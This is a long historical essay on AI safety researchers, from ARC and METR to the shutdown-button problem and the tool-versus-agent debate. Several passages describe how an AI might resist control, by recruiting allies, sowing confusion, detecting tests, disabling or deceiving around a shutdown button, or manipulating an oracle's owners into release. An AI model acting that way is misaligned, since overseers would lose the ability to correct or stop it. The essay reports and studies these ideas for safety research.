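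This is a simple case of the 2018 problem of an overseer who can examine a model's reasoning. ARC's researchers worked on it as a game in which one player proposes a training method and another imagines an AI that would defeat it. In early 2022 ARC invited outsiders to join in and awarded $274,000 for promising proposals, though none of them solved the problem.

ARC also did more practical work through a team led by Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI. The team tested whether models could do dangerous things, such as copying themselves to new computers and acquiring money. It examined early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their release in March 2023. At the end of that year it became an independent organisation called METR, which still tests the most advanced models. This testing doesn't require knowing how to align a superintelligence, and it can give developers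 and governments the evidence of danger they would need to stop development.

In April 2024 Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up to test advanced models. Elizabeth Kelly was the institute's director, though Patel once called Christiano its head.

### The OpenAI board and the Hinton Lectures

Christiano explained his return to OpenAI in his statement of 9 September 2026. He believed that AI might soon do all AI research, though it could take anywhere from several months to several years. These AI systems would then build better AI researchers, and within six months the field might make more progress in algorithms than it had in nearly a decade. He expected people to permanently lose control of the resulting AI unless alignment methods improved, and put the risk of this happening over the next year at 4 per cent.

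Christiano did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on course to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, but he joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce it considerably if it tried. He said his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and asked people to judge every developer by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. That is sensible advice, because having a respected safety researcher on the board could reassure the public even if the company became no safer.

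In the second week of November he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, an annual series that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton hosts. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reported his description of how an AI might resist control by recruiting human allies and setting people with conflicting aims against one another. If a government then tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not know whether the AI was causing the trouble or whether officials or companies were abusing their power. Tests might give little warning, because AI systems can already recognise some of them and adjust their behaviour.

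He told the audience that developers should probably slow down now, until they had the means to slow down later. By this he meant not training bigger and smarter models for the time being, not giving up AI. He recognised that each company fears its rivals will continue if it slows down. Gibbs noted that he was especially worried about the United States concluding that further development is unsafe when an adversary already has the technology.

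On 16 November he made a related case to Patel, speaking as a private citizen. He wanted AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise China might steal a superintelligence as it emerged, and the companies would find it much harder to stop even if they saw their own systems going wrong. He thought better reward signals would help with the next few generations of models, but that no single existing approach had better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. The remaining hope was that AI systems would work out a solution themselves as they improved. Amplification rested on a similar hope, but with a person in charge of every round.

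## What did Carl Shulman and Stuart Armstrong take into academic research?

Carl Shulman and Stuart Armstrong took their ideas to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where they could turn arguments familiar from LessWrong into papers that academics might read and cite. Armstrong, a mathematician, was on the staff. Shulman worked elsewhere but was a research associate, which gave him an Oxford affiliation and co-authors there.

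FHI published technical reports quickly, and its researchers later placed some of them in journals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modeled competition between AI developers mathematically and appeared in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016. When the report came out, a LessWrong user posted its abstract and asked readers for the most similar work they knew. The circle of researchers was still small, and four of the seven works the paper cited came from FHI or the Singularity Institute. The circle also depended on Oxford's goodwill. The university's philosophy faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and the institute closed in April 2024.

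### Shulman's early papers

Shulman began writing conference papers for the Singularity Institute in 2009. That year, in "Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions", he argued that states might race to build advanced AI because the winner could gain an overwhelming military advantage. A state that feared losing might accept a high risk of accident. But an AI that escaped control would threaten every state, including the one that built it, so rivals would also have a reason to agree on limits.

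In 2010 Shulman and Anders Sandberg, a researcher at FHI, examined a popular argument that cheap computers would soon lead to human-level AI. They argued that if hardware were plentiful but nobody knew how to write the software, AI would arrive later but more abruptly. Suppose the computing power for one human-level AI costs $1 million today and halves in price every two years. If the software exists today, $1 million runs one AI. If the software takes another 20 years, the same money runs 1,024 of them, and they can all start work on improving AI at once.

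A long wait is therefore not necessarily safe. The argument is strongest if the software comes as a single discovery while hardware sits unused. In the deep learning era, companies have instead bought computing power as fast as they could while improving their software.

In 2012, Shulman and Bostrom took another of the forum's interests into the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, examining the argument that human-level AI cannot be very hard to build because blind evolution produced human intelligence. They pointed out that even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion, anyone considering the argument must live on such a planet, so our existence is little evidence that intelligence evolves easily. They looked for evidence less open to this problem, such as fairly clever animals on evolutionary branches separate from ours, including octopuses and crows.

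### A race between two teams

In the 2013 model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

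A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, so it does not mind who wins when e = 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1. The number μ measures how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is small, the teams are nearly equal in ability and a reckless one can easily overtake the rest.

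For example, two teams have μ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Both have set safety at 0.8, and one considers lowering it by 0.01. This would raise its chance of winning by 0.01, and each extra win is worth 0.8, so it would gain 0.008. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins would now be riskier by 0.01, so it would lose 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team lowers its safety. The other team reasons in the same way, and both keep cutting until safety reaches 0.5, where the gain and the loss are each 0.005. Neither can then do better by changing alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The risk of disaster is now 50 per cent, and both teams would have been better off if both had chosen complete safety.

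In general, for n teams, safety is s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where e is enmity. If enmity falls from 1 to 0.5 in this example, safety rises to 1 and the risk disappears.

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know more. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), again up to 1, so weaker teams take more risk. If every capability is public, the leader's safety level depends on its lead, Δ. A rival will cut corners to overtake the leader if the leader's safety level is above Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level. A leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 at full enmity (e = 1) and 0.6 at half (e = 0.5).

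The paper's formulas give these risks of disaster when μ = 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them raise the risk, as one would expect. More surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams don't know where they stand. A team without that knowledge has to choose a middling level of caution, whereas a team that knows it is behind, or only just ahead, has a clear reason to take risks.

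More competitors can occasionally lower the risk. If ability matters a great deal (μ = 5) and teams know only their own capability, the risk at half enmity falls from 3 per cent with two teams to about 1.3 per cent with five, because five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects, which they summed up as "Friendly teams make friendly AIs." They gave less weight to secrecy, partly because it makes trust harder to build. Teams in their model can learn about each other's abilities, but they have no way to inspect each other's precautions or commit to maintaining their own, as any agreement would require.

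Nobody can measure e or μ for real companies, so the percentages are not forecasts. But the model shows that a group of developers can reach a dangerous outcome even when none of them is careless by its own standards. Christiano described this fear in Toronto thirteen years later, when he said that each company expects its rivals to carry on if it slows down.

### Sharing the world with digital minds

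In "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" (2021), Shulman and Bostrom considered what people would owe to computer programs that could suffer or flourish. Such minds could copy themselves in minutes, think much faster than people and perhaps feel much greater pleasure. Under a moral theory that simply adds up well-being, humanity might be obliged to give them everything.

Shulman and Bostrom compared three ways to divide the world's resources:

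- Humans get everything.
- Digital minds get everything.
- Digital minds get 99.99 per cent and humans get 0.01 per cent.

Someone who wants to maximise total well-being should find the last option, which leaves humans 0.01 per cent of resources, about 99.99 per cent as good as giving digital minds everything. Humans might like it almost as much as keeping everything themselves, because an economy run by digital minds could be so large that 0.01 per cent of it would make every human very rich. People who disagree about the moral theory could therefore settle on a compromise in which each side gives up little.

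The arithmetic works only if the division lasts. Digital minds that can vote and multiply without limit could soon outvote humans and take the remaining 0.01 per cent, so the paper also discussed limits on reproduction and changes to voting rules. In a follow-up, "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society", Bostrom and Shulman suggested that companies store copies of their AI systems, so that people could make amends later if they turned out to have mistreated the systems.

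### The long interviews

Shulman reached a much larger audience through two very long interviews that Dwarkesh Patel released in June 2023. In them, he used the history of computer chips to explain why AI research might speed itself up. Chips improved roughly a million-fold between the early 1970s and the 2010s, which is 20 doublings. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues had estimated that the research effort behind them grew 18-fold over about the same period, or a little over four doublings. So each doubling of effort produced nearly five doublings of performance.

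Human researchers take decades to train, so their numbers grow slowly. If AI systems do the research, each improvement in AI also adds to the research effort. Let r be the number of doublings in AI research ability that follow from one doubling of effort. If r is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, until something else runs short. If r is less than 1, progress slows down unless people add more computing power. The history of chip improvements suggests that r is high, but AI algorithms may not follow the same pattern. Even researchers who think a thousand times faster still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

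In the summer of 2024, Shulman gave a two-part interview to the 80,000 Hours podcast. In the first part, on the economy and national security, he pointed out that a human brain runs on about 20 watts. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs a fifth of a cent an hour, so an AI as efficient as a brain could do skilled work for almost nothing. In the second part, on politics, he described what trustworthy AI advisers might have done during the COVID-19 pandemic.

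COVID cost the world more than $10 trillion, so governments could have justified spending hundreds of billions over a decade to prevent it. Shulman argued that an adviser everyone trusted would have made that clear before the outbreak. It would have told local officials in Wuhan to report the first cases, and they would have been less afraid of blame because they were following accepted advice. In the United States, it would have warned the president that the Centers for Disease Control was blocking other laboratories' tests while its own test did not work. It would then have pointed out each delay in vaccine trials, including when committees went home for the weekend before making a decision.

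His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that politics is about power as well as knowledge, and that an opposition party might ask the same adviser how to delay a vaccine until after an election. Shulman replied that some people already forecast such events better than others, so forecasting them is a skill, and that politicians would find it harder to ignore advice that voters could also see. He worried more about trust, because people would have good reason to doubt ChatGPT if it recommended rules that happened to favour OpenAI. Wei Dai has also put some hope in such advisers.

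Shulman also discussed how military AI could make coups easier. A would-be dictator today needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and enough of them may refuse. Machines that obey whoever commands them would remove that obstacle. He wanted military AI to have built-in rules against joining a coup, outside checks that the rules were working, and a requirement that several parties support any change to the rules.

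Shulman opposed the six-month pause in AI development that an open letter called for in 2023, although he agreed with a later letter that compared the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. He argued that a pause does the most good when AI is close to automating AI research, because a few extra months could then determine whether safety work is finished in time, and governments would have clearer evidence of danger. He thought a voluntary pause in 2023 would have stopped only the most worried companies and let the least worried catch up. He preferred a binding international agreement to control the pace of AI development during the most dangerous period.

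This argument for waiting weakens as that period approaches. By November 2026 Christiano thought developers should probably slow down. The two men may disagree less about pauses than their statements suggest, since they made them more than two years apart.

### Influence without much of a record

Many people in the field believe that Shulman's private advice has mattered more than his papers. Wiblin told listeners that Shulman's visions of superhuman AI had been "highly influential". When Wiblin asked effective altruists for questions before the 2024 interview, one asked why there weren't more people like Shulman. Richard Ngo counts Shulman among the field's founders, and Bostrom thanked him in *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book that brought AI risk to a wide readership.

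He has had access to decision-makers. He advised Open Philanthropy for years, and said in 2024 that he was concentrating on research and advice rather than finding grants. *Carl Shulman*, an anonymous profile on the AI Prophecy Index website, also lists an FHI associateship from 2012 to 2024 and a past job as director of careers research at 80,000 Hours. It claims that he has shaped how the leaders of AI companies picture the future, but an unsigned profile is poor evidence for that.

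All this shows that Shulman is highly regarded among people who know one another well. Podcast hosts have a reason to praise their guests, and friends who reached the same conclusions together may misremember who persuaded whom. A grantmaker or company head describing a particular decision that Shulman changed would be better evidence. Little such evidence is public, so his private influence is likely but impossible to measure.

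Working in private fits his view of how AI policy gets made. He wrote in 2024 that the public has always been wary of new technology, but that leaders will go ahead with it if they think the public's fears are mistaken and the economic and military rewards are large. He therefore thought the opinions of experts whom governments trust would be decisive.

By 2026 Shulman was also an investor. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote *Situational Awareness*, a widely read essay about the approach of superhuman AI, and then started a hedge fund of the same name. Goldman (2025), in a *Fortune* profile of Aschenbrenner, put the fund at $1.5 billion. According to *Situational Awareness LP* (2026), a blogger's study of the fund's regulatory filings, the March 2026 filing listed Shulman as director of research and owner of 25 to 50 per cent of the fund's management firm.

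The fund suffered heavy losses that July and sold much of its portfolio, AsiaOne reported in *Gen Z AI star Leopold Aschenbrenner's $57b hedge fund faces meltdown* (2026). The sum in the headline is probably in Singapore dollars, since AsiaOne is based in Singapore. In November, Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* described plans to rebuild the fund and resume trading with borrowed money. It is unclear whether Shulman still works at the fund. If he does, he has a large financial interest in the subject people ask his advice on.

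### How well do people predict AI?

Armstrong's study with Kaj Sotala, "How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To" (2012), used 257 past predictions about AI that the Singularity Institute had collected. Of these, 95 included a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala compared each date with the year of the prediction.

More than a third of the predicted dates were 15 to 25 years away when the predictions were made. That is close enough to be exciting but too distant for the prediction to be tested soon. People had been making predictions in this range for decades, so many of the early dates had already passed without any such AI. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them, and found no support for it.

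The finding that attracted the most attention, that experts' predictions looked just like everybody else's, was wrong. In 2016 Katja Grace noticed that the data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column that classified how each person had justified a prediction, and both agreed that they had made a mistake. Grace could find the error because they had published their data, but by then people had been repeating the claim for four years.

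There is still reason to distrust any single forecast that places AI about two decades away, but that doesn't mean such forecasts must fail. A person who said "15 to 25 years" in 2012 was predicting AI between 2027 and 2037, which now looks like a reasonable guess.

### An AI that only answers questions

In "Thinking Inside the Box", published in *Minds and Machines* in 2012, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that a powerful AI that only answers questions, which they called an oracle, would be safer than one free to act in the world, but still dangerous. Its owners could cut it off from the internet, restrict who may talk to it and erase its memory after each question, but they would still have to read its answers. A clever oracle might persuade them to release it, as Yudkowsky had persuaded Shulman in the 2005 experiment, or give them a design that does something they do not understand.

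Armstrong later looked for ways to remove an oracle's motive to manipulate people. Suppose that its owners want to know the price of a share next week, and that the oracle earns a reward for accuracy. It might give an answer that makes itself come true, for instance by causing a panic. In a proposal he developed with Xavier O'Rorke, the owners proceed as follows:

1. The oracle writes down its prediction.
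2. A random device decides whether anyone will see it. One time in a hundred, say, the device hides it from everybody.
3. If the prediction is hidden, the owners wait a week, and a computer compares it with the real price and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
4. If people read the prediction, the oracle gets the same fixed reward whatever happens.

The oracle can earn a higher reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by influencing readers. It therefore predicts what would happen if its answer went unread.

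This limits what people can ask. The method works for a share price, which people can check without seeing the oracle's answer, but not for a new medicine, which they can't test without reading the answer. For other questions, Armstrong and O'Rorke suggested making the oracle choose from a short list of safe answers, which gives it little room to manipulate anyone. In 2019 Armstrong offered LessWrong readers $1,000 in prizes for good questions to ask such systems.

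Companies instead sell agents that write and run programs, send messages and use websites, because customers will pay more for finished work than for advice. Armstrong's proposals may still be useful for a few questions where manipulation would be especially harmful.

### The shutdown button

An AI that acts in the world needs an off switch, but a capable AI may have a reason to disable it. In 2010, Armstrong proposed a remedy called utility indifference. "Corrigibility", a paper he presented with Soares, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky in January 2015, started from that proposal and gave the field the term in its title.

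Suppose that an AI expects a value of 10 if it carries on with its task and 1 if people press the button and it shuts down. If p is the probability that they press it, the AI expects

(1 − p) × 10 + p × 1 = 10 − 9p.

The AI does better when p is smaller, so it has a motive to hide the button, disable it or deceive the people near it. Raising the value of shutdown to 20 would only reverse the problem, because the AI would then try to get people to press the button.

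Armstrong's remedy is a correction that makes the two outcomes equal. The AI receives an extra 9 whenever people press the button, so that it expects

(1 − p) × 10 + p × (1 + 9) = 10,

whatever p is. It no longer gains by preventing the press or by causing it. More generally, the correction for each action is the value the AI expects if nobody presses the button, minus the value it expects if somebody does.

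The four found serious faults in this approach. The AI is indifferent to whether people press the button, so it has no reason to keep the button working. It would leave out the button's wire if that saved a cent. It might also build a second AI to help with its task and give it no button, since it gains nothing from having a helper that obeys one.

The correction can also reward an AI for arranging to be shut down at convenient moments, which the paper calls managing the news. Suppose a project has an even chance of success and is worth 10 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, so the AI should expect 5. But the AI could arrange for people to press the shutdown button whenever the project fails. If nobody presses the button, the project has succeeded, so the expected value in that case is 10. The correction then raises the value of being shut down to 10 as well. The AI now expects 10 overall,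 although the project is no more likely to succeed.

Armstrong worked on other versions of indifference to prevent this, but the paper left the main problem open. Nobody had written down a goal that would make an AI accept shutdown, keep its shutdown button working, pass the same behaviour on to its successors and otherwise do its job.

Armstrong came to think that the problem was not limited to the formula. In a later forum comment, he wrote that corrigibility cannot work without some human values, because an AI has to know what people would count as interference or deception. He also suspected that corrigibility requires so many human values that achieving it is almost as hard as solving alignment completely. If he is right about that, people cannot postpone the difficult questions about values by building a corrigible AI first, as some of Dai's critics hope to do.

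### Why behaviour does not reveal values

In 2018, Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, a machine learning researcher, proved that watching what people do is not enough for an AI to learn human values. Their paper, "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents", appeared at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference.

Economists often assume that people choose what they want most, in which case choices reveal wants. But people also make mistakes. To explain their behaviour, an AI has to work out both what they want (a reward function, R) and how they turn wants into actions (a planner, p). It sees only the result, p(R). Suppose that Alice keeps losing money at poker. All these explanations fit what she does:

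- She wants to win and plays badly.
- She wants to lose and plays well.
- She wants nothing, and simply has a habit of making these moves.
- She wants to make exactly the moves she makes, and succeeds perfectly.

Watching Alice for longer does not help, because each explanation can fit whatever she does next. For any set of values, some planner would turn them into her behaviour.

Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by using Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the rule fails here. The last two explanations are about as simple as any explanation of Alice's behaviour can be, since they require little more than a description of that behaviour. The true explanation is probably more complicated, because it also has to specify which of her moves are mistakes and why. An AI that follows this rule could therefore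 conclude that Alice is perfectly rational and wants to lose.

The result applies to the method Christiano and his colleagues had published a year earlier. They assumed that people usually choose the clip they like better. If they had instead assumed that people usually choose the clip they like less, and reversed the sign of every reward, their model would have predicted exactly the same choices. They couldn't tell from the comparisons alone which model was right, so they had to assume that people's choices reflect what they like.

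The usual reply to the theorem is that hardly anyone would take the reversed model seriously. People guess one another's wishes fairly well because they share many assumptions, such as that a person who screams is probably not enjoying the experience. Armstrong accepted this but argued that designers have to put such assumptions into the machine, because it will not learn them from the data. The difficult cases are those where people disagree about what counts as a mistake. For example, when a man who has sworn to lose weight eats a slice of cake, he may be giving in to weakness or changing his mind.

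### Aligned AI

Armstrong left academic research to start a company, Aligned AI, with Rebecca Gorman, an American entrepreneur who had been working with him on AI safety. Companies House's *Company Overview for ALIGNED AI LIMITED (13798390)* gives 13 December 2021 as the date of incorporation. EA Forum's *Aligned AI* dates the public launch to February 2022 and describes the firm as a benefit corporation, a business with a stated social purpose, in this case reducing existential risk.

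The company's central idea was value extrapolation, which means carrying a goal correctly from the situations an AI has seen to new ones. Armstrong gave the example of a trading program that has learned to make as much money as possible. In its first job, money is a good stand-in for what its owners want, but a much more powerful version might pursue money in ways that ruin them. It would be safe if it inferred that money was only a means for people to satisfy their preferences, and adjusted its goal to match. In *We're Aligned AI, AMA*, a question-and-answer session in March 2022, Armstrong repeated the company's claim that solving value extrapolation was "necessary and almost sufficient for alignment".

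Some readers who knew Armstrong's research were unconvinced. One commenter on his *Why I'm co-founding Aligned AI* (2022) would have welcomed a business that wanted to try out some promising ideas, but to them the announcement seemed to promise a solution based on an approach that people had argued about for years, without explaining what had changed. The doubt was fair given Armstrong's own theorem, because an AI that extrapolates values needs someone to supply assumptions about which extensions of a goal people would accept.

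Gorman told forum users why she and Armstrong had made Aligned AI a for-profit company. When she used to ask him how alignment research would get into real systems, he would say that DeepMind, OpenAI and similar companies would build it in. She would then ask how it would reach everybody else, and they started Aligned AI to do that. They also hoped to attract talented people who would otherwise take highly paid jobs and give part of their salaries to charity. *Rebecca Gorman, co-founder of Aligned AI*, a profile from the university's enterprise centre, EnSpire Oxford, lists ACE, EquitAI and ClassifAI as methods that had become products or patents. In the accompanying interview, Gorman said the company's money had come from the founders and individual investors.

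In March 2025 Armstrong and Gorman, who were still publishing research together, proposed an explanation for a problem other researchers had found in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. When those researchers trained it to write insecure computer code, it also began to express cruel or power-hungry views on unrelated subjects, which they called emergent misalignment. In *Go home GPT-4o, you're drunk*, Armstrong and Gorman argued that the new training had broken the controls OpenAI had added, so the model had gone back to imitating the ordinary human writing it first learned from rather than becoming evil.

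To test this, they repeated the training and asked the altered model and the original the same questions, inviting them to respond to devout believers of several religions or to act drunk. They collected 100 responses from each model. An unmodified GPT-4o then judged whether a person or a machine had probably written each response, and it attributed the altered model's answers to a person much more often. The difference appeared for all the real religions but not for Jedi, which they included as a control.

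One of the original researchers replied that this was the wrong comparison. The earlier study had also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that a user wanted for teaching. Those models became less coherent too, but they gave malicious answers far less often. Armstrong and Gorman had compared the altered model only with the original GPT-4o, so they could not tell whether insecure code had a distinct effect. They had already conceded that their theory did not explain the model trained on secure code, or why training on numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, had an effect similar to that of insecure code.

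Companies House listed Aligned AI as active in the spring of 2024, with a registered office in Thame, near Oxford. It is unclear whether the company was still in business in late 2026. No leading AI developer is known to use its methods.

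## How did Luke Muehlhauser go from blogger to director to grantmaker?

Luke Muehlhauser wrote about religion before he wrote about AI. He grew up in an evangelical Christian family in Minnesota and lost his faith as a young man. In 2008 he started a blog, Common Sense Atheism, where he assessed arguments about God and interviewed philosophers for a podcast. He thought atheists often lost debates to the Christian philosopher William Lane Craig because they had not studied Craig's arguments.

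He made a similar complaint on LessWrong in January 2011. In "The Neglected Virtue of Scholarship", he urged members to read the existing research on a question before trying to answer it themselves. Later that month he asked them to name the best textbook on every subject. They had to have read at least two others on the same subject and explain why their choice was better. In March he pointed out that much of the philosophy in the Sequences resembled the work of W. V. Quine, an American philosopher who saw philosophy as continuous with science. The forum's work on program equilibrium showed that members needed his advice about reading existing research.

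Muehlhauser joined the Singularity Institute as an intern in 2011. He spent more than 100 hours on its first strategic plan, and on 7 November he became executive director of the Institute, which was then eleven years old. He had never run a charity, and he recalled that many of his early improvements came from *Nonprofit Kit for Dummies*.

### Karnofsky's critique

Holden Karnofsky, the Institute's most important outside critic, first heard Yudkowsky's ideas in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell, from a circle that included Michael Vassar and Carl Shulman. In a blog post for GiveWell (2010), he judged that the Institute was not a strong opportunity for donors, but he planned to attend its Singularity Summit and encouraged others to go. The next year he spoke with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the Institute. In the transcript, Tallinn and Karnofsky (2011) disagreed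 about how useful early research could be. Tallinn wanted to see work on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AI if it behaved unexpectedly. Karnofsky compared some of the Institute's work to designing Facebook before anyone used the internet.

Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (May 2012) explained at length why GiveWell would not recommend the Institute. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Holden Karnofsky*, it became LessWrong's most-upvoted article up to that time, even though it criticized the charity behind the forum.

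Karnofsky first questioned the Institute's goal of building a Friendly AI. He put the chance of catastrophe from switching one on at more than 90 per cent, even if the Institute had written a formal argument that its goals were safe and 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument. He quoted Wei Dai's point that cryptographers, after decades of practice, still make mistakes in security proofs or in the definitions behind them. Karnofsky added that the programmers might choose the wrong values or give the AI a faulty picture of the world. He thought complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test and adjust them.

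He saw a safer alternative in AI that works as a tool and has no goals of its own. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can ask for another, and the program has no motive to trick them. Both a tool and an agent would start by calculating which action would do most to increase some quantity, given the available data. They differ in the next step:

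- A tool explains the calculation to the user, including the likely effects of the action.
- An agent carries out the action.

Programmers can separate these steps in most software, so Karnofsky thought they could leave out the instruction to act. People could then use a very powerful tool to study AI safety, which might make all the Institute's earlier theory unnecessary. Some supporters had told him that an AI that rewrites its own code must become an agent. He answered that programmers could stop the rewriting after a set number of rounds and still have a better tool. Others said that somebody would build an agent anyway, to gain power. Karnofsky doubted that anyone so reckless would slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness, so he thought security measures would help more.

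Karnofsky also doubted that AI would jump suddenly from ordinary software to superintelligence, as the Institute expected. He thought specialised programs might transform the world first and make any theory from 2012 obsolete. Developers might also be unable to separate intelligence from friendliness, he argued, since the only way to judge the intelligence of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, was to see how helpful it was. He put the chance at over 90 per cent that the Institute's distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would prove meaningless or unimportant. He expected the Institute's work to have no effect or, if it had one, to increase the danger by encouraging people to build agents.

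### The replies

Yudkowsky answered the argument about tools in June, and Muehlhauser replied to the whole post in July with *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*. It summarised Yudkowsky's case that tools and agents require the same safety expertise, because both need a model of the world and somebody has to notice what the mathematics would do in practice. Yudkowsky's example was AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent, whose equations imply that it would try to seize control of its own reward signal. Yudkowsky also thought Karnofsky was wrong to expect a ready answer on tools, because each critic had a different favourite solution. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for instance, wanted to merge people with machines.

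Muehlhauser added that developers have an incentive to build agents because agents are more powerful than tools. Even if six teams are careful enough to build only tools, the seventh may build an agent. This argument has held up well, since AI companies first sold chatbots that mostly answered questions and then turned them into agents that carry out tasks. But the same history supports Karnofsky's expectation that useful tools would come first and that developers would work on ability and helpfulness together. Little of what companies now do to align their models comes from the theory the Institute was developing in 2012.

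Muehlhauser agreed that Friendly AI was extremely hard, but thought that not trying would be worse. He also denied that the case for working on AI risk depended on a fast takeoff. He had outlined a more general argument with Christiano, Shulman and the philosopher Nick Beckstead. They argued that machines would eventually do most tasks, because people can copy and modify them easily, but might not do what people like. Research could improve the odds that they would, but it might take so long that people should not wait to see what kind of AI arrives. Many AI safety organisations still make roughly this case.

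Karnofsky's complaints about the organisation were harder to dispute, and Muehlhauser conceded a good deal.

| Karnofsky's complaint | Muehlhauser's reply |
|---|---|
| Few impressive people endorsed the Institute | Generally true, but it had not tried very hard to win endorsements |
| It avoided tests of its own ability, such as making a successful product | Products would distract from its mission, but it should test itself where it could |
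| Its staff believed without good evidence that they were unusually rational | They were probably more rational than most people, but had often overestimated this, himself included |
| It spent most of its time on things other than AI theory | It had to attract donors and recruits before it could form a research team |

Supporters had often told Karnofsky that even a tiny chance of saving the world would justify a donation. He rejected that reasoning, and so did Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, who thought the chance was not tiny. Karnofsky suggested that donors worried about human extinction put their money in a fund and wait for a better opportunity. Muehlhauser thought it would be easier to reform the Institute than to start a new one, which would have to find its own donors and researchers and relearn the same lessons.

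### What changed at the Institute

The reforms had started before Karnofsky's post. Muehlhauser had already introduced monthly progress reports, and he wrote in a comment below the post that the Institute was undergoing "comprehensive changes". Karnofsky welcomed the reports and the strategic plan, but he still saw no clear targets for judging the Institute.

The Institute's finances needed urgent attention. In 2009 two employees had stolen $118,803, or 22 per cent of that year's budget of $541,080. The Institute won court judgments for the full amount in 2012, but by July it had recovered only several thousand dollars. Muehlhauser reduced the number of accounts and had at least three staff members check them regularly. The treasurer, who was neither an employee nor a board member, also checked them regularly.

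The Institute also narrowed its work. In early 2011 staff told Karnofsky that Vassar was planning a panel of experts to make sense of research on subjects such as diet and nutrition. In 2012 CFAR took over the Institute's rationality training. That December, Singularity University, a separate organisation that runs courses on new technology, acquired the Singularity Summit. The Institute agreed to change its name to avoid confusion with the university, and became MIRI in January 2013. Research workshops became a regular part of its work that year.

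Muehlhauser had estimated that a serious research team would cost at least a few million dollars a year, several times the 2009 budget. MIRI did not reach that level while he was director. He left it better run and with a clear purpose, which answered many of Karnofsky's complaints about management, though his reforms could not establish that mathematical logic was the right thing to study.

### Karnofsky changes his mind

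In January 2014, Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky (2014) recorded a conversation about existential risk. Muehlhauser wanted to know Karnofsky's views because his last guess at them had apparently been wrong. Karnofsky said he was interested in global catastrophic risks, a broader category that includes disasters humanity would survive.

Over the next two years, Karnofsky became convinced that AI was one of the most important of these risks. He explained the change in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) and in a longer document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*. His earlier doubts had relied heavily on the assumption that any really important subject would have experts, and that if those experts did not endorse MIRI's arguments, they must have good reasons. His best guess at those reasons was the distinction between tools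 and agents.

Karnofsky began to doubt this after moving to San Francisco in 2013, where he met more people who worked on AI. Their colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's questions or afraid of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have specific counterarguments. He skimmed Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before it was published in 2014 and thought it made much the same case as MIRI, only more clearly, so he expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. Instead, Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, agreed that aligning AI with human values was a problem. The criticisms Karnofsky read did not persuade him, and he saw no AI researcher use his argument about tools. Reports from the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015 confirmed his new view. He decided that no existing field had the relevant expertise and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the subject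 than Bostrom and MIRI's staff.

Progress in machine learning also weakened his argument about tools. He had assumed that people would be able to see how an AI reached its conclusions, but neural networks are very hard to inspect. Reinforcement learning might make an agent easier to build than a tool.

His opinion of effective altruists improved too. He had thought that some of them used simple logic to reach strange conclusions without investigating deeply. But when Open Philanthropy examined causes they favoured, such as farm animal welfare and preparing for pandemics, it often judged those causes outstanding. He had also believed that projects rarely succeed without regular feedback from results, but when he read about the history of philanthropy, he found many donors who had achieved a great deal mainly by thinking ahead.

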